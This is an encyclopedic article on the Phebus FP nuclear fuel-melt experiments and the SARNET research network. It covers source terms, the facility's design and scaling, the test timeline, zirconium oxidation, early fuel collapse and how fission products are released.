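# The Phebus fission product experiments and the SARNET severe accident research network

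## Core-melt accidents and the institutes that study them

Phebus FP was a programme of five experiments on what happens to radioactive material when the core of a nuclear power reactor melts. "FP" stands for fission products, the radioactive elements that form when uranium atoms split. Between 1993 and 2004, at Cadarache in the south of France, researchers overheated small quantities of reactor fuel inside the Phebus research reactor until the fuel broke down and melted. In four of the five tests, they tracked the escaping radioactivity through heated pipes into a tank representing the reactor building. IRSN, a French public institute, launched the programme in 1988 with the European Commission and the electricity company EDF. The United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland also took part. The programme ended in 2010 and, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre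 (JRC), occupied about 80 people a year. IRSN also coordinated SARNET, the Severe Accident Research Network, which pooled Europe's research on core-melt accidents with EU funding from 2004 to 2013. SARNET's members incorporated the Phebus results into computer programs that simulate accidents, and ran smaller experiments on questions the Phebus tests had left unanswered.

### From lost cooling to a release

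Operators can stop the splitting of uranium within seconds by dropping control rods into the core, but the fission products already in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat is 6 or 7 per cent of full power right after shutdown and still around half a per cent after a day. For a core that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away some 20 tonnes of water an hour.

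Phebus FP dealt with pressurised water reactors, the type used in all of France's nuclear power plants. Their fuel is uranium oxide, a ceramic, in pellets stacked inside long thin tubes of zirconium alloy (the cladding). Pumps drive water past these fuel rods at about 155 times atmospheric pressure and on through steam generators, where it heats a second loop of water. If a pipe breaks or the pumps lose power, and the emergency systems also fail, the water level falls and leaves the rods in steam, which cools them poorly. The cladding swells and bursts. Above roughly 1,200°C, the zirconium reacts quickly with the steam, producing hydrogen and so much heat that the temperature can rise uncontrollably. The fuel melts at around 2,800°C, but it dissolves in the surrounding molten metal at lower temperatures. An accident that melts at least part of the core is called a severe accident.

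Fission products then have several barriers to cross on the way out: the pellet, the cladding, the reactor's coolant system, and the containment, which is the thick, nearly leak-tight building around the reactor. Soffer, Burson and colleagues (1995), in *Accident Source Terms for Light-Water Nuclear Power Plants*, divided the journey into phases for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and put a typical duration and quantity on each. First the gas that has collected between pellet and cladding comes out. Then the core melts inside its steel vessel. If the melt eats through the bottom of the vessel, it attacks the concrete below and drives out more material; meanwhile some of what had settled in the coolant pipes evaporates again. Their figures for a pressurised water reactor, as shares of everything in the core that reaches the containment, are these:

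| Phase | Duration | Noble gases | Iodine group | Caesium group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap release | 0.5 hours | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Melting inside the vessel | 1.3 hours | 95% | 35% | 25% |
| Melt attacking concrete | 2 hours | 0 | 25% | 35% |
| Late release from the coolant system | 10 hours | 0 | 10% | 10% |

The last two phases start together, when the vessel fails. The values are for a melt at low pressure, where steam sweeps material out of the pipes before much of it can stick. At high pressure the material spends longer in the pipes, and more of it stays in the coolant system. The shares are tiny for the heavy, less volatile elements. While the core melts inside the vessel, 0.05 per cent of the cerium group, which includes plutonium, escapes into the containment.

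Iodine and caesium matter so much to the public largely because they boil off hot fuel easily and a core holds plenty of both. The noble gases, xenon and krypton, escape even more completely, but they react with almost nothing, do not settle on the ground, and disperse. Iodine-131, which people take in through air and milk, has a half-life of eight days and concentrates in the thyroid gland, so it dominates the dose in the first weeks. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years. It binds to soil and goes on irradiating people who live there, and it is the main reason land can stay closed for decades after an accident.

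How much of either leaves the plant depends heavily on its physical form. Vapour that cools in the pipes condenses into an aerosol, a suspension of fine solid or liquid particles in a gas. Particles settle, stick to walls and wash out under sprays, and a filter catches most of them. Iodine gas is harder to remove, and organic iodine compounds such as methyl iodide are harder still. Estimating the harm from an accident therefore requires knowing the amount, timing and chemical form of the released material, which engineers together call the source term. The phrase can refer to what enters the containment or to what escapes from it. The numbers in the table are for material entering the containment, nearly all of which an intact containment would hold back.

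### Three Mile Island and the iodine rule

Before 1979 regulators assumed all of this for licensing instead of calculating it. Two NRC guides, based on a 1962 report, required designers to assume that a core melt would immediately release all the noble gases and half the iodine into the containment, and that half of that iodine would quickly settle on surfaces. The guides also specified the iodine's chemical form as 91 per cent elemental iodine (a gas under these conditions), 5 per cent particles and 4 per cent organic compounds. According to Soffer and colleagues, the quantities came largely from experiments in the late 1950s in which researchers heated irradiated fuel pellets. The 1962 report had also included 1 per cent of the solid fission products, among them caesium, but the guides left these out. Engineers sized valves, sprays and filters in plants across the United States for a sudden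 release of iodine gas.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the second unit of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and the core partly melted. *Reassessing releases* (1985), an article by Rosen and Jankowski for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), collected what investigators had learned about the accident. Temperatures in parts of the core had reached 2,800°C, and as much as a fifth of the core may have ended up at the bottom of the vessel. About half the zirconium alloy had oxidised, producing some 460 kilograms of hydrogen, which implies that around ten tonnes of metal had reacted with steam. More than 20 per cent of the iodine and more than half of the caesium had left the coolant system.

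Yet very little of either was in the containment air. Most of it was in the basement water, and releases to the environment were very low. If the licensing rule had been right about iodine, far more of it would have been in the air.

The evidence from Three Mile Island did not fully support some observers' conclusion that the danger from severe accidents had been greatly overestimated. It came from one accident, in which the vessel and containment held, and no instrument had recorded the chemical form of the iodine as it left the core. Alkaline water captures iodine gas as well as iodine salts, and the plant's design included a spray additive to keep the water alkaline. The accident therefore showed that the old rule could be badly wrong about where iodine ends up, but it did not show what the correct rule was.

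Regulators had little to replace it with. The only worked-out release figures came from the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 NRC risk assessment that had used generic upper estimates. Rosen and Jankowski remark that people kept quoting its numbers "in the absence of any other", and the NRC relied on them in part when it set the size of emergency planning zones around plants. A realistic replacement had to be based on the physics, which required knowing the temperatures, pressures, oxygen supply, chemical reactions and particle sizes for many different accident sequences. Rosen and Jankowski also doubted that a single table of numbers could ever describe light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water and include the pressurised type, because results from one plant did not apply to another.

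The NRC began a major research effort around 1981, and in 1995 Soffer and colleagues published a table for each of the two main reactor types, warning that the values were typical and not upper limits. They almost completely reversed the old rule on the form of iodine. At least 95 per cent of the iodine entering the containment would be caesium iodide, a salt that travels as an aerosol and dissolves in water. That estimate came from calculated accident sequences, so its accuracy depended on the chemistry in the calculations. It also covered only the iodine's form on entering the containment. Radiation then turns the water pools acid unless someone controls the acidity, and acid pools release large fractions of their dissolved iodine back into the air as gas.

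### Calculating an accident, and checking the calculation

Nobody can melt a full-size core to measure what it releases, so engineers rely on accident codes, computer programs that calculate the course of a severe accident from the first loss of water to the release of radioactive material. In the 1980s, the NRC's researchers developed a package of separate programs that ran in sequence. One calculated release from the fuel, the next calculated deposits in the coolant system, and others covered the attack on concrete and the particles in the containment. Later codes, such as the American MELCOR and the European ASTEC, put the whole sequence into one tool. Such codes connect many physical models in series, so an error in an early model carries through to all the later ones.

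The disagreements could be large. For Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, one calculation gave 5,600 kilograms of non-radioactive aerosol from the melt's reaction with concrete, and a later one with MELCOR gave about 1,000. Soffer and colleagues did not choose between them and told designers to work out a value for themselves, which fairly reflected the state of knowledge but gave little help to anyone sizing a filter.

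Experiments narrow such gaps in two ways. A separate-effect test isolates one phenomenon under controlled conditions, such as iodine dissolving in irradiated water, so that researchers can fit a model to it. An integral test runs the whole chain together, from melting fuel to the containment. Separate-effect tests are cheaper, and they are much easier to interpret because only one thing changes. Their weakness, according to *The objectives of the Phébus FP experimental programme and main findings*, is that researchers must assume the separate results can be added together, and cannot know whether they have left out an important phenomenon. Some chemical forms can also be properly observed only when all the materials from the core are present together. An integral test can reveal a missing phenomenon but is poorly suited to explaining it, because a surprising reading at the end of the chain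 may have several causes further up.

The fuel in such a test has to resemble fuel from a working plant, and the usual measure is burn-up, the energy produced per tonne of uranium, in gigawatt-days. Fuel with higher burn-up contains more long-lived fission products, and its pellets are more cracked and porous. Soffer and colleagues cautioned that their figures might not hold above about 40 gigawatt-days per tonne, where early evidence suggested that fuel could crumble to powder. The bundle in the last Phebus test was well below that level, at 24.5 gigawatt-days per tonne according to *Phébus FPT3*.

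### Technical support organizations

IRSN, which led both Phebus FP and SARNET, was a technical support organization (TSO), a body that gives a nuclear regulator scientific and technical expertise. Although some TSOs are decades older, the IAEA did not devote a publication to their practices until 2018, when it published *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions*.

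In a licensing case, the operator owns the plant, writes its safety case and has prime responsibility for safety. The regulator decides whether the plant may run and can order it to shut down. The TSO checks the operator's calculations, often by repeating them with its own codes, and gives the regulator an opinion, but it has no power to license or forbid anything. A national laboratory may know just as much physics, but it works for many sponsors, often helps to develop reactors as well as assess them, and has no duty to give the regulator a judgement on a particular plant by a particular date.

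In practice these roles overlap. Soffer and colleagues worked in the NRC's own research office, and the NRC bought much of its source term research from national laboratories such as Sandia and Oak Ridge. The Norwegian nuclear regulator's *Setting up a National Technical Support Organization for Nuclear Safety and Security* (DSA, 2024) concluded that no one organizational model works in all circumstances. The French arrangement was distinctive because the people who reviewed safety cases and the people who ran large experiments belonged to the same institute. IRSN gave two aims for Phebus FP, to reduce the uncertainty about releases and to strengthen its own capacity for expert assessment and crisis management. The second aim reflects IRSN's role as a TSO, since in an emergency the government would ask its experts how much iodine was about to be released.

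IRSN, the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety, was called IPSN until 2002 and has been part of the French nuclear safety authority ASNR since January 2025. EDF runs France's nuclear power plants, and IRSN reviewed its safety cases. The JRC is the European Commission's in-house scientific service and took part in the experiments on the Commission's behalf. The CEA, France's atomic energy research organization, operated the Phebus reactor, which started up in 1978. According to IRSN (2017), the reactor hosted two series of tests before the fission product programme, one on loss-of-coolant accidents and one on severely damaged fuel.

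## How the Phebus facility reproduced a core melt at 1/5000 scale

The Phebus reactor's driver core supplied neutrons that split uranium in a small test bundle at its centre. The heat of that fission melted the bundle, but not the driver core's own fuel. Steam then carried the released material through about 25 metres of pipe into a steel tank. Clément and Zeyen (2005), in *The Phebus Fission Product and Source Term International Programmes*, put the bundle, pipes and tank at roughly 1/5000 the scale of their counterparts in a French plant that generates 900 megawatts of electricity.

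The layout was based on an accident with a break in the cold leg, the pipe that carries water from the steam generator back towards the reactor vessel. In such an accident, whatever escapes from the core has to pass through the steam generator's narrow tubes before it reaches the containment. The planners wanted to know how much radioactive material would stick in those tubes and whether operators could keep it there, according to Jones, Zeyen and Sangiorgi (2015), in *Consolidated Interpretation Report*. Early on, they also considered bubbling the gas through pools, injecting water into the circuit and studying biological effects, but they dropped these ideas.

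### The path of the material

The driver core stood in a pool of water and held 1,816 rods in 36 fuel elements. It could reach 38 megawatts and run at 20 megawatts for several days (Belpomo, Cabrillat and Dousson, *The PHEBUS Facility and Related Studies*). A vertical test cell 124 millimetres across ran through the middle of the core. Four barriers separated the fuel in the cell from the pool water, and the designers allowed for up to 6 kilograms of molten irradiated fuel in the cell.

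The test bundle contained about 10 kilograms of fuel in 20 rods, each a metre long, around one control rod. The control rod was included because its metals also evaporate in an accident and react with the fission products. Fuel rods from a commercial plant are about four metres long, so the team needed shorter ones that had already been used in a reactor, and found them at BR3, a small Belgian power reactor. In FPT1, the second test, two of the 20 were instead fresh rods carrying instruments (Bottomley, Brémier and colleagues, 2000, *EPMA of Melted UO2 Fuel Rods*).

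For most of FPT1, steam entered the bottom of the bundle at 2.2 grams a second. Multiplied by 5,000, that is 11 kilograms a second, or about 40 tonnes an hour, the rate at which a 3,000-megawatt core boils off water when its decay heat is around one per cent of full power. The first test, FPT0, used 3 grams a second, which Jones and colleagues consider too high to be representative.

Gas left the bundle at up to 1,600°C, rose through a cone into a pipe 30 millimetres wide, turned a right angle and travelled another ten metres horizontally. Heaters kept the pipe walls at 700°C. This hot line had no exact counterpart in a plant. It carried the material out of the reactor, and the designers wanted as little as possible to stick on the way. Little stuck in the horizontal part, but much more did just above the bundle, where the gas cooled abruptly. In the first two tests, about half of all the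 material deposited in the circuit settled before the steam generator tube.

That tube was an inverted U, 20 millimetres wide, with its walls at 150°C. The gas cooled from 700°C to nearly 150°C as it climbed the first leg, which was about four metres tall. A plant's steam generator has thousands of much longer tubes. The designers chose the single Phebus tube's width to match the gas speeds and concentrations of a cold leg break, and correctly judged that most of the deposits would form within its length. A last stretch of pipe, also at 150°C, led to the containment vessel. At the FPT1 steam flow and about twice atmospheric pressure, gas would cover the whole route in three or four seconds, leaving little time for slow chemical reactions to finish.

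The containment vessel was an upright 10-cubic-metre cylinder of polished stainless steel. The vessel and most of the circuit stood inside the caisson, a sealed 350-cubic-metre chamber in a building that the French had put up next to the reactor for these tests. A nozzle near the bottom of the vessel blew the gas upwards. A recess below the nozzle, called the sump, held 100 litres of water. Three cylinders known as condensers hung above the nozzle.

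The circuit could deliver about 40 kilograms of steam over five hours, far more than 10 cubic metres can hold at a moderate pressure. Part of each condenser was therefore cold enough (73 to 76°C in FPT0) for steam to condense on it. The water ran into a collector, which the operators emptied into the sump from time to time. Another part of each condenser stayed hot and dry for comparison. Both parts were painted because the walls of a real reactor building are painted and paint reacts with iodine.

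### What the instruments could see

A test device held more than a hundred sensors, most of them for temperature, pressure and flow. The researchers measured the radioactive material largely by gamma spectrometry, which identifies an isotope by the energies of the gamma rays it emits. Detectors aimed at the steam generator tube tracked deposits as they built up. The two main sampling stations were Point C, at the end of the hot line, and Point G, after the steam generator tube. Filters and gas capsules at both stations collected material at chosen moments in the test, and other equipment took samples of the sump water.

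The researchers knew much less about chemical compounds. A gamma detector can identify iodine-131, but it can't show whether the iodine is in caesium iodide, silver iodide or iodine gas. To separate the vapours, FPT0 used a tube whose wall grew cooler along its length, so that each vapour would condense at its own temperature, but the tube did not open until ten seconds after the reactor had shut down. The iodine in it condensed between 430 and 220°C, a range that fits several compounds, and the same device gave no results in FPT1. Jones and colleagues conclude that Phebus supplied no data on which compounds were present. Statements about the chemistry in the pipes are therefore calculated, or inferred from where each element settled. The researchers also could not measure the flow or the release directly above the bundle as it happened.

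After the test, operators moved the bundle, still upright, to a station in the reactor building for radiographs and tomography. Tomography combines X-ray or gamma images from many angles into cross-sections, so the researchers could see where the melt had gone without disturbing it. According to Blanc, Clement and von der Hardt, technicians then cut the first bundle into sections in the hot cells at Cadarache, and laboratories at Saclay, near Paris, did the destructive examination. The FPT1 bundle went to the European Commission's Institute for Transuranium Elements in Karlsruhe, where Bottomley and colleagues examined polished slices under the microscope and measured their composition with an electron beam.

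### One test by the clock

Belpomo and Dousson (2005) list the sequence as 8 days, 36 hours and 5 hours in a slide presentation with the same title as the paper on the facility. The eight days were for making iodine-131, because the fuel had left the BR3 reactor years earlier and its original iodine-131 had decayed. The operators ran the driver core for about a week with the bundle in place, while water at the pressure of a working plant and up to 320°C cooled the rods. Eight days is one half-life of iodine-131, so the amount reaches half the level at which decay would balance production.

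Over the next 36 hours, the operators shut the reactor down, drained the water from around the bundle and connected the steam supply and the circuit. About 12 per cent of the iodine-131 decayed in that time.

In FPT1, on 26 July 1996, the operators heated the fuel by restarting the driver core and raising its power in steps. The runaway reaction between cladding and steam began about two and a half hours later and lasted some 40 minutes. Over the next hour and a quarter, the fuel heated further and a molten pool formed. Metal that had not reacted the first time, mostly near the bottom of the bundle, oxidised in a second burst. The operators shut the reactor down after 4 hours and 52 minutes. Steam kept flowing for another 19 minutes, until they closed the valves to the containment vessel.

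Inside the vessel, steam stopped condensing about 6.4 hours after the start, and by 8.3 hours the air was practically free of particles. The operators waited about 64 hours in all because the iodine measurements needed steady temperatures. They then washed the deposits from the vessel floor into the sump and followed the iodine as it moved between water, paint and air. Fabre, Gouhier and colleagues, in *PHEBUS Facility*, put the period of live measurement at four days.

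The same paper describes the work that followed as taking place in a "particular hostile environment". The test fuel contained about 200,000 curies of radioactivity (a curie is 37 billion decays a second), and about 60,000 of them moved into the circuit and the vessel. Four weeks later, decay had reduced that to about 500. The short-lived iodine was decaying too, so the teams could not wait that long for every sample. They removed the urgent ones by remote control and sent them to a hot cell for counting.

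Next they rinsed the circuit with nitric acid, cerium solutions and water with various additives. The rinsing lowered the radiation, and the researchers measured the material it removed from the walls so that they could compare the amount released from the fuel with the amount they had found. They then cleared the worst hot spots with remote tools, which took about three months, before workers in ventilated suits dismantled the pipes by hand for no more than two hours a day each. After FPT1, cleaning the caisson took another three months. The team also had to install and test a new circuit, so over two years passed before the facility was ready again.

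Analysis took longer still, about five years per test according to IRSN's *Programme accident grave PHEBUS PF*. The final report on FPT0 came out in 1998 and the one on FPT1 in 2001.

### The five tests

The table follows Clément and Zeyen's published test matrix, with the tests in chronological order. Burn-up is in gigawatt-days per tonne of uranium.

| Test | Date | Fuel | Burn-up | Control rod | Steam | Sump |
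|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPT0 | 2 December 1993 | Fresh, with 9 days in Phebus | Near zero | Silver-indium-cadmium | Plentiful | pH 5 |
| FPT1 | 26 July 1996 | BR3 rods | 23 | Silver-indium-cadmium | Plentiful | pH 5 |
| FPT4 | 22 July 1999 | Crushed fuel from an EDF plant | 38 | None | Passed through debris | None |
| FPT2 | 12 October 2000 | BR3 rods | 32 | Silver-indium-cadmium | Scarce | pH 9, evaporating |
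| FPT3 | 18 November 2004 | BR3 rods | 24 | Boron carbide | Scarce | pH 5, evaporating |

A sixth test, FPT5, never took place.

FPT0 was mainly a trial of the equipment. Its bundle released roughly 150 grams of material, but only 16.5 milligrams were fission products, and nearly all the rest came from the structure and the control rod. In FPT1 the bundle released 195 grams, of which 40 per cent were fission products. FPT1 also had a lower steam flow and a faster rise in power, but the two tests were otherwise very similar, so they form the cleanest comparison in the series.

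When steam was plentiful, some always remained after the cladding had reacted, and the gas stayed oxidising. When steam was scarce, the cladding used up most of it for part of the test and hydrogen took its place, which changes the compounds that fission products form. FPT2 tested scarce steam, but it also used fuel with a higher burn-up, added boric acid to the steam and had an alkaline sump that evaporated towards the end. FPT3 replaced the silver-indium-cadmium control rod with boron carbide, which newer French plants and many boiling water reactors use. It also went back to an acid sump and exposed samples of the catalyst that plants install to burn off hydrogen. Each test took years of work, so the partners changed several things at once. As a result, a difference between FPT1 and FPT2, for example, seldom has one obvious cause, and researchers had to separate the causes with calculations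 and smaller experiments.

FPT4 dealt with a later stage of an accident, when the rods have collapsed into rubble and the rubble starts to melt, and with elements that hardly evaporate at lower temperatures, such as plutonium. Gaillot, Guentay and Zeyen (1999), in *Nuclear Aerosol Filtering in the PHEBUS FP FPT4 Debris Bed Experiment*, describe a bed of 3.2 kilograms of crushed fuel and 0.8 kilograms of oxidised cladding fragments. The experiment had no circuit or containment vessel. Five metal filters above the bed were meant to catch the released material one after another as the temperature rose, and only the pressure drop across a filter showed that it was filling up.

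Published accounts disagree on the fuel burn-up and date of FPT4. Gaillot and colleagues, writing before the test, put the burn-up at 33 gigawatt-days per tonne, while later papers by Clément and Zeyen and by Jones and colleagues give 38. The later figure is more likely to reflect the fuel that the team used. Belpomo and Dousson date the test to 1998, but both later papers give the exact day in July 1999. A conference abstract from September 1999 describes the test in the future tense, which is hard to reconcile with 1998.

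### What a factor of 5,000 distorts

The fuel, steam flow and volume were scaled down by similar factors to keep concentrations realistic. The Phebus vessel has a volume of 10 cubic metres, which is 1/5000 of the free volume of a French 900-megawatt reactor building (about 50,000 cubic metres). The fuel matches this factor only approximately, since a core of that size holds about 72 tonnes of uranium and a 10-kilogram bundle is about 1/7000 of that. If the same share of the fission products escaped in both cases, their concentration in the vessel would be about 30 per cent lower than in the plant, which is a modest error.

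Surfaces do not shrink by the same factor. When a vessel keeps its shape and its volume falls by 5,000, every length falls by the cube root of 5,000, which is 17.1, and every area by 17.1 squared, which is 292. Each cubic metre of gas then has 5,000/292, or about 17 times, as much wall around it. A closed cylinder as tall as it is wide shows the effect:

| Volume | Height | Inner surface | Surface per cubic metre |
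|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 m³ | 40 m | 7,500 m² | 0.15 m² |
| 10 m³ | 2.3 m | 26 m² | 2.6 m² |

The gap with a real plant is smaller, since the floors, walls and equipment inside a reactor building add a lot of surface area. It still matters for iodine gas, which sticks to surfaces. The designers dealt with part of the problem by making the vessel walls bare steel and keeping them too hot for steam to condense on. This confined the paint and the condensation to the condensers, whose area they could choose. But the vessel still had too much bare steel, which also absorbs iodine.

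Particles in the FPT0 vessel measured about 3 micrometres. At that size they sink at roughly 0.3 millimetres a second, so they take about two hours to fall 2.3 metres and a day and a half to fall 40 metres in a real building. During the longer fall, particles would collide, clump together and come down faster. Jones and colleagues accept that clumping played too small a part in Phebus for this reason. The air in the vessel also stayed fairly dry in the first two tests, at a relative humidity below 90 per cent, so those tests provide no data on particles that soak up water and grow heavier.

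The fuel bundle introduced other distortions. A full core is several metres across, and its hot centre may be melting while the edges are still intact, so releases from different stages overlap. The small bundle went through each stage more or less as a whole, releasing a distinct burst of material each time. The sheaths of the thermocouples in the bundle contained rhenium, a metal that is absent from a power reactor and can bind caesium. Jones and colleagues found no clear evidence either way on whether it changed the caesium chemistry. Below the bundle there was no vessel for the melt to penetrate and no concrete, so the tests covered only the part of an accident in which the core melts inside the reactor vessel.

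Surprising results from FPT0 raised doubts about the facility itself. FPT1 confirmed some of those results and, according to *LWR severe accident simulation*, a synthesis of the FPT0 results, removed doubts about "possible fundamental shortcomings" of Phebus. Repetition makes a leak or a faulty instrument an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence that the facility's small scale did not affect the results, because both tests used the same circuit and vessel, and any effect of their size would have appeared both times.

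For this reason, analysts use Phebus readings to test accident codes rather than multiplying them by 5,000 to predict what a plant would release. They enter the facility's dimensions, including its short tube and low ceiling, into a code and compare the calculated result with the measured one. If the two agree, analysts have better grounds for trusting the code with a plant's dimensions, at least for processes that work the same way at both sizes.

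## How the fuel broke down and released its fission products

In each of the four bundle tests, the fuel's breakdown began with the reaction between its zirconium cladding and steam:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

When one kilogram of zirconium reacts completely with steam, it produces about 44 grams of hydrogen. The kilogram contains about 11 moles of zirconium, and each mole frees two moles (4.03 grams) of hydrogen. The reaction uses nearly 400 grams of steam and releases about 6.4 megajoules, several times the heat needed to melt the metal.

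### Why the reaction runs away

The oxide forms a layer on the metal, and further oxygen has to diffuse through it. At constant temperature, oxidation therefore follows a parabolic law, w² = Kt, where w is the oxygen taken up per unit of surface area and t is the time. The rate is K/(2w), so a layer twice as thick grows half as fast.

K rises steeply with temperature, following K = A exp(−Q/RT), where A and Q come from experiments, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. In the widely used Cathcart correlation, Q is 167 kilojoules per mole, which makes K ten times as large at 1,500°C as at 1,200°C. The heat a rod radiates only doubles over the same range. Once the reaction produces heat faster than the rod can lose it, the rod gets hotter and the reaction speeds up, until the steam or the metal runs out or the metal melts and flows away.

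In FPT0 the runaway started at about 1,550°C. In *Final Interpretation Report of the PHEBUS test FPT0 (Bundle Aspects)*, Mueller, Toth and colleagues (2007) link this to a change in the oxide's crystal structure near that temperature, which lets oxygen through more easily. At a height of 70 centimetres, the heating rate jumped from 1°C a second to as much as 12°C, and the fuel reached over 2,400°C within about a minute. The reaction front moved down from the top of the bundle and reached 40 centimetres about 400 seconds later, where the heating was slower and the peak temperature much lower.

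Hydrogen production peaked at about 0.2 grams a second. At that rate, the reaction consumed 4.5 grams of zirconium and 1.8 of the 3 grams of steam entering each second. It released about 29 kilowatts of heat, more than the 24 kilowatts of nuclear power at which the operators later held the bundle. Over the whole test, the bundle produced 125 ± 10 grams of hydrogen, about 90 per cent of it during the runaway. This total corresponds to 2.8 kilograms of oxidised zirconium.

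### When the oxide shell breaks

The FPT0 runaway was more violent than analysts had calculated before the test. Clément and Zeyen report that analysts still could not reproduce it when they repeated the calculations with the actual test conditions, so the models were at fault.

Part of the problem was the rate law at high temperature. The European COLOSS project recommended the Cathcart correlation below 1,550°C and a faster one, by Prater and Courtright, above it. Both were added to the German code ATHLET-CD, and it predicted the timing of the runaway more accurately. IRSN's ICARE2 still used an older correlation, and its calculated runaway was slower than the real one and 200 seconds late.

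The other part concerned molten metal. Oxygen-rich cladding metal melts at about 1,980°C, but its oxide stays solid for another 700 degrees. The melt therefore sits trapped between the pellet and a shell of oxide, and steam goes on reacting with it through the shell. When the shell breaks, the metal runs down to a cooler part of the bundle and the reaction at the original height largely stops. The amount of hydrogen thus depends on when the shell gives way, and the codes used a simple threshold for this, based on temperature and oxide thickness. Analysts revised the thresholds after FPT0. Mueller and colleagues list these:

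| Code | Thin oxide shell fails at | Thick oxide shell fails at | Dividing thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELCOR | 2,130°C | 2,130°C | None |
| ICARE2 | 2,330°C | 2,430°C | 0.25 mm |
| ATHLET-CD | 1,980°C | 2,180°C | 0.30 mm |

With these settings, ICARE2 calculated 119 grams of hydrogen for FPT0 and ATHLET-CD calculated 108. Both totals are reasonable, although both codes underpredicted hydrogen production by 10 to 20 grams during the runaway and made up a little of the difference later. According to Clément and Zeyen, the revised thresholds also work for FPT1 and FPT2.

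Assuming that the oxide shell around the fuel rods fails only at a high temperature gives roughly the right amount of hydrogen but the wrong melt behaviour. If the shell at the top of the FPT0 bundle had held until 2,330°C, the trapped metal would have dissolved at most 8 per cent of the fuel beside it and oxidised completely within about 150 seconds, leaving none to run down later. But when technicians cut the bundle open, they found that molten metal had dissolved 35 to 40 per cent of the fuel at a height of 94 centimetres, shrinking most pellets there from 8.2 millimetres across to between 6 and 7.

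A more detailed model, SVECHA, from the Russian nuclear safety institute IBRAE, offers an explanation in which the shell can fail in two ways. During slow heating, the growing oxide fills the gap around the pellet and squeezes the trapped liquid until the shell bursts. When the temperature rises by more than about 5 degrees a second, the molten metal instead dissolves the shell from the inside until it is too thin to hold the metal. In SVECHA's calculation for FPT0, the shell failed less than a minute after the runaway began, just after the metal had melted. The metal then collected in small pools between the rods. A pool exposes less surface to the steam than a thin film does, so the metal lasted longer and dissolved far more fuel.

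This account fits the dissected bundle much better than a fixed threshold does. It also explains why analysts never agreed on a single failure temperature, since the calculated value varies by about 400 degrees with the conditions. *Development of mechanistic cladding rupture model for severe accident analysis* continued the work on a physical criterion by applying a new model to the last test in the series.

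### Fuel that collapsed early

Mueller and colleagues consider the large mass of molten fuel the most surprising result of FPT0. The test's planners had regarded melting mainly as a way to release fission products, because they believed other facilities had already studied core damage well enough.

The bundle collapsed in stages, more than half an hour after the runaway. At 14,350 seconds temperatures jumped on the west side, and 380 seconds later they jumped on the east and south-east. Most codes treat a bundle as the same all the way round, so they cannot reproduce this lopsided collapse. By the end about half the fuel had liquefied. About 2.4 kilograms of material had moved down and formed a plug that blocked about three-quarters of the cross-section, with a cavity above it. The damaged core at Three Mile Island also had a plug with a cavity above it.

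No calculation before the first tests had predicted that the fuel would collapse so early. Clément and Zeyen estimate that the rods turned into a molten pool at 2600 ± 200 K (about 2,330°C), whereas pure uranium dioxide melts at about 3100 K. Clement (2013), in *The objectives of the Phebus FP experimental programme and main findings*, counts the early collapse among the programme's most important lessons.

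The collapse was somewhat less surprising than the gap of 500 degrees suggests, because codes already allowed for the fact that mixed uranium and zirconium oxides melt at a lower temperature than either oxide alone. They used 2800 K, which is just inside the uncertainty of the measurement. The temperatures are uncertain because the thermocouples failed as the melt reached them. Analysts also argued for years over how much heat escaped through the insulating shroud around the bundle. Mueller and colleagues do not entirely rule out that parts of the FPT0 bundle exceeded 2800 K. However, the later bundles and small-scale tests also point to a collapse below that temperature, so a measurement error in FPT0 alone is a poor explanation.

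Researchers have offered several physical explanations:

- Molten zirconium dissolved the fuel. Dissolution should stop when the melt is saturated, but calculations show that it continues if the pellet is only a few degrees hotter than the melt. New solid oxide then forms in the melt while more of the pellet dissolves.
- Leftover zirconium, iron or silver stayed between the pellets and the cladding and lowered the melting point of the oxides around it.
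- Thermal stress broke the rods while they were still solid. The pieces fell into a lower zone, where metal was present and dissolved them.
- Steam oxidised the fuel itself. Uranium dioxide can take up extra oxygen, and fuel with too much of it melts sooner.
- Fission gas made the fuel swell and crack.

Swelling cannot fully explain the breakdown, because FPT0 used almost fresh fuel with hardly any fission gas. Extra oxygen in the fuel is a better-supported explanation. *New modelling of the U–O–Zr phase diagram in the hyper-stoichiometric region* calculated that in oxidising conditions liquid can appear at 2600 K at atmospheric pressure, and at about 2500 K at twice that pressure, which is close to the pressure in the Phebus circuit. Examiners found 0.3 to 0.4 extra oxygen atoms per uranium atom in fuel from the upper part of the FPT1 bundle.

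There is also direct evidence that metal dissolved the fuel, from the shrunken pellets in FPT0. In FPT2, where steam was scarce, Barrachin, Gavillet and colleagues (2014), in *Fuel and fission product behaviour in early phases of a severe accident*, found local melt where fuel had reacted with the cladding or with oxides of stainless steel. The two processes probably acted together, in proportions that depended on how much steam was available.

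Most analysts lowered the fuel's "melting temperature" in their codes to between 2500 and 2600 K as a shortcut. ICARE2 then calculated 2.9 kilograms of displaced material and ATHLET-CD calculated 3.8, compared with the measured 2.4. This shortcut is tolerable for a test whose results are already known. But the lowered temperature stands in for reactions that depend on steam, metal and heating rate, so it may be wrong for a plant accident in which those differ.

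### How fission products leave a pellet

A fuel pellet consists of grains about a hundredth of a millimetre across, and most fission products form inside them. To escape, an atom has to diffuse to the edge of its grain, evaporate into the cracks and pores, and pass into the gas. How easily it escapes depends mainly on the element. In the French VERCORS programme, funded by EDF and IRSN, the CEA measured this by heating short pieces of irradiated power-plant fuel in a hot cell in Grenoble. The table combines the FPT0 releases that Mueller and colleagues report with the classes that *Behaviour of fission products under severe PWR accident conditions* (Pontillon and Ducros, 2010) drew from VERCORS.

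| Class | Main elements | Share released in FPT0 |
|---|---|---|
| Volatile | Noble gases, iodine, caesium, tellurium, antimony | Iodine and tellurium 100%, caesium 84% |
| Semi-volatile | Molybdenum, barium, technetium | Barium under 3% |
| Low-volatile | Ruthenium, strontium, lanthanum, europium, cerium | Under 3% |
| Non-volatile | Zirconium, neodymium | Very low |
| Actinides | Uranium, plutonium | Uranium 0.13% |

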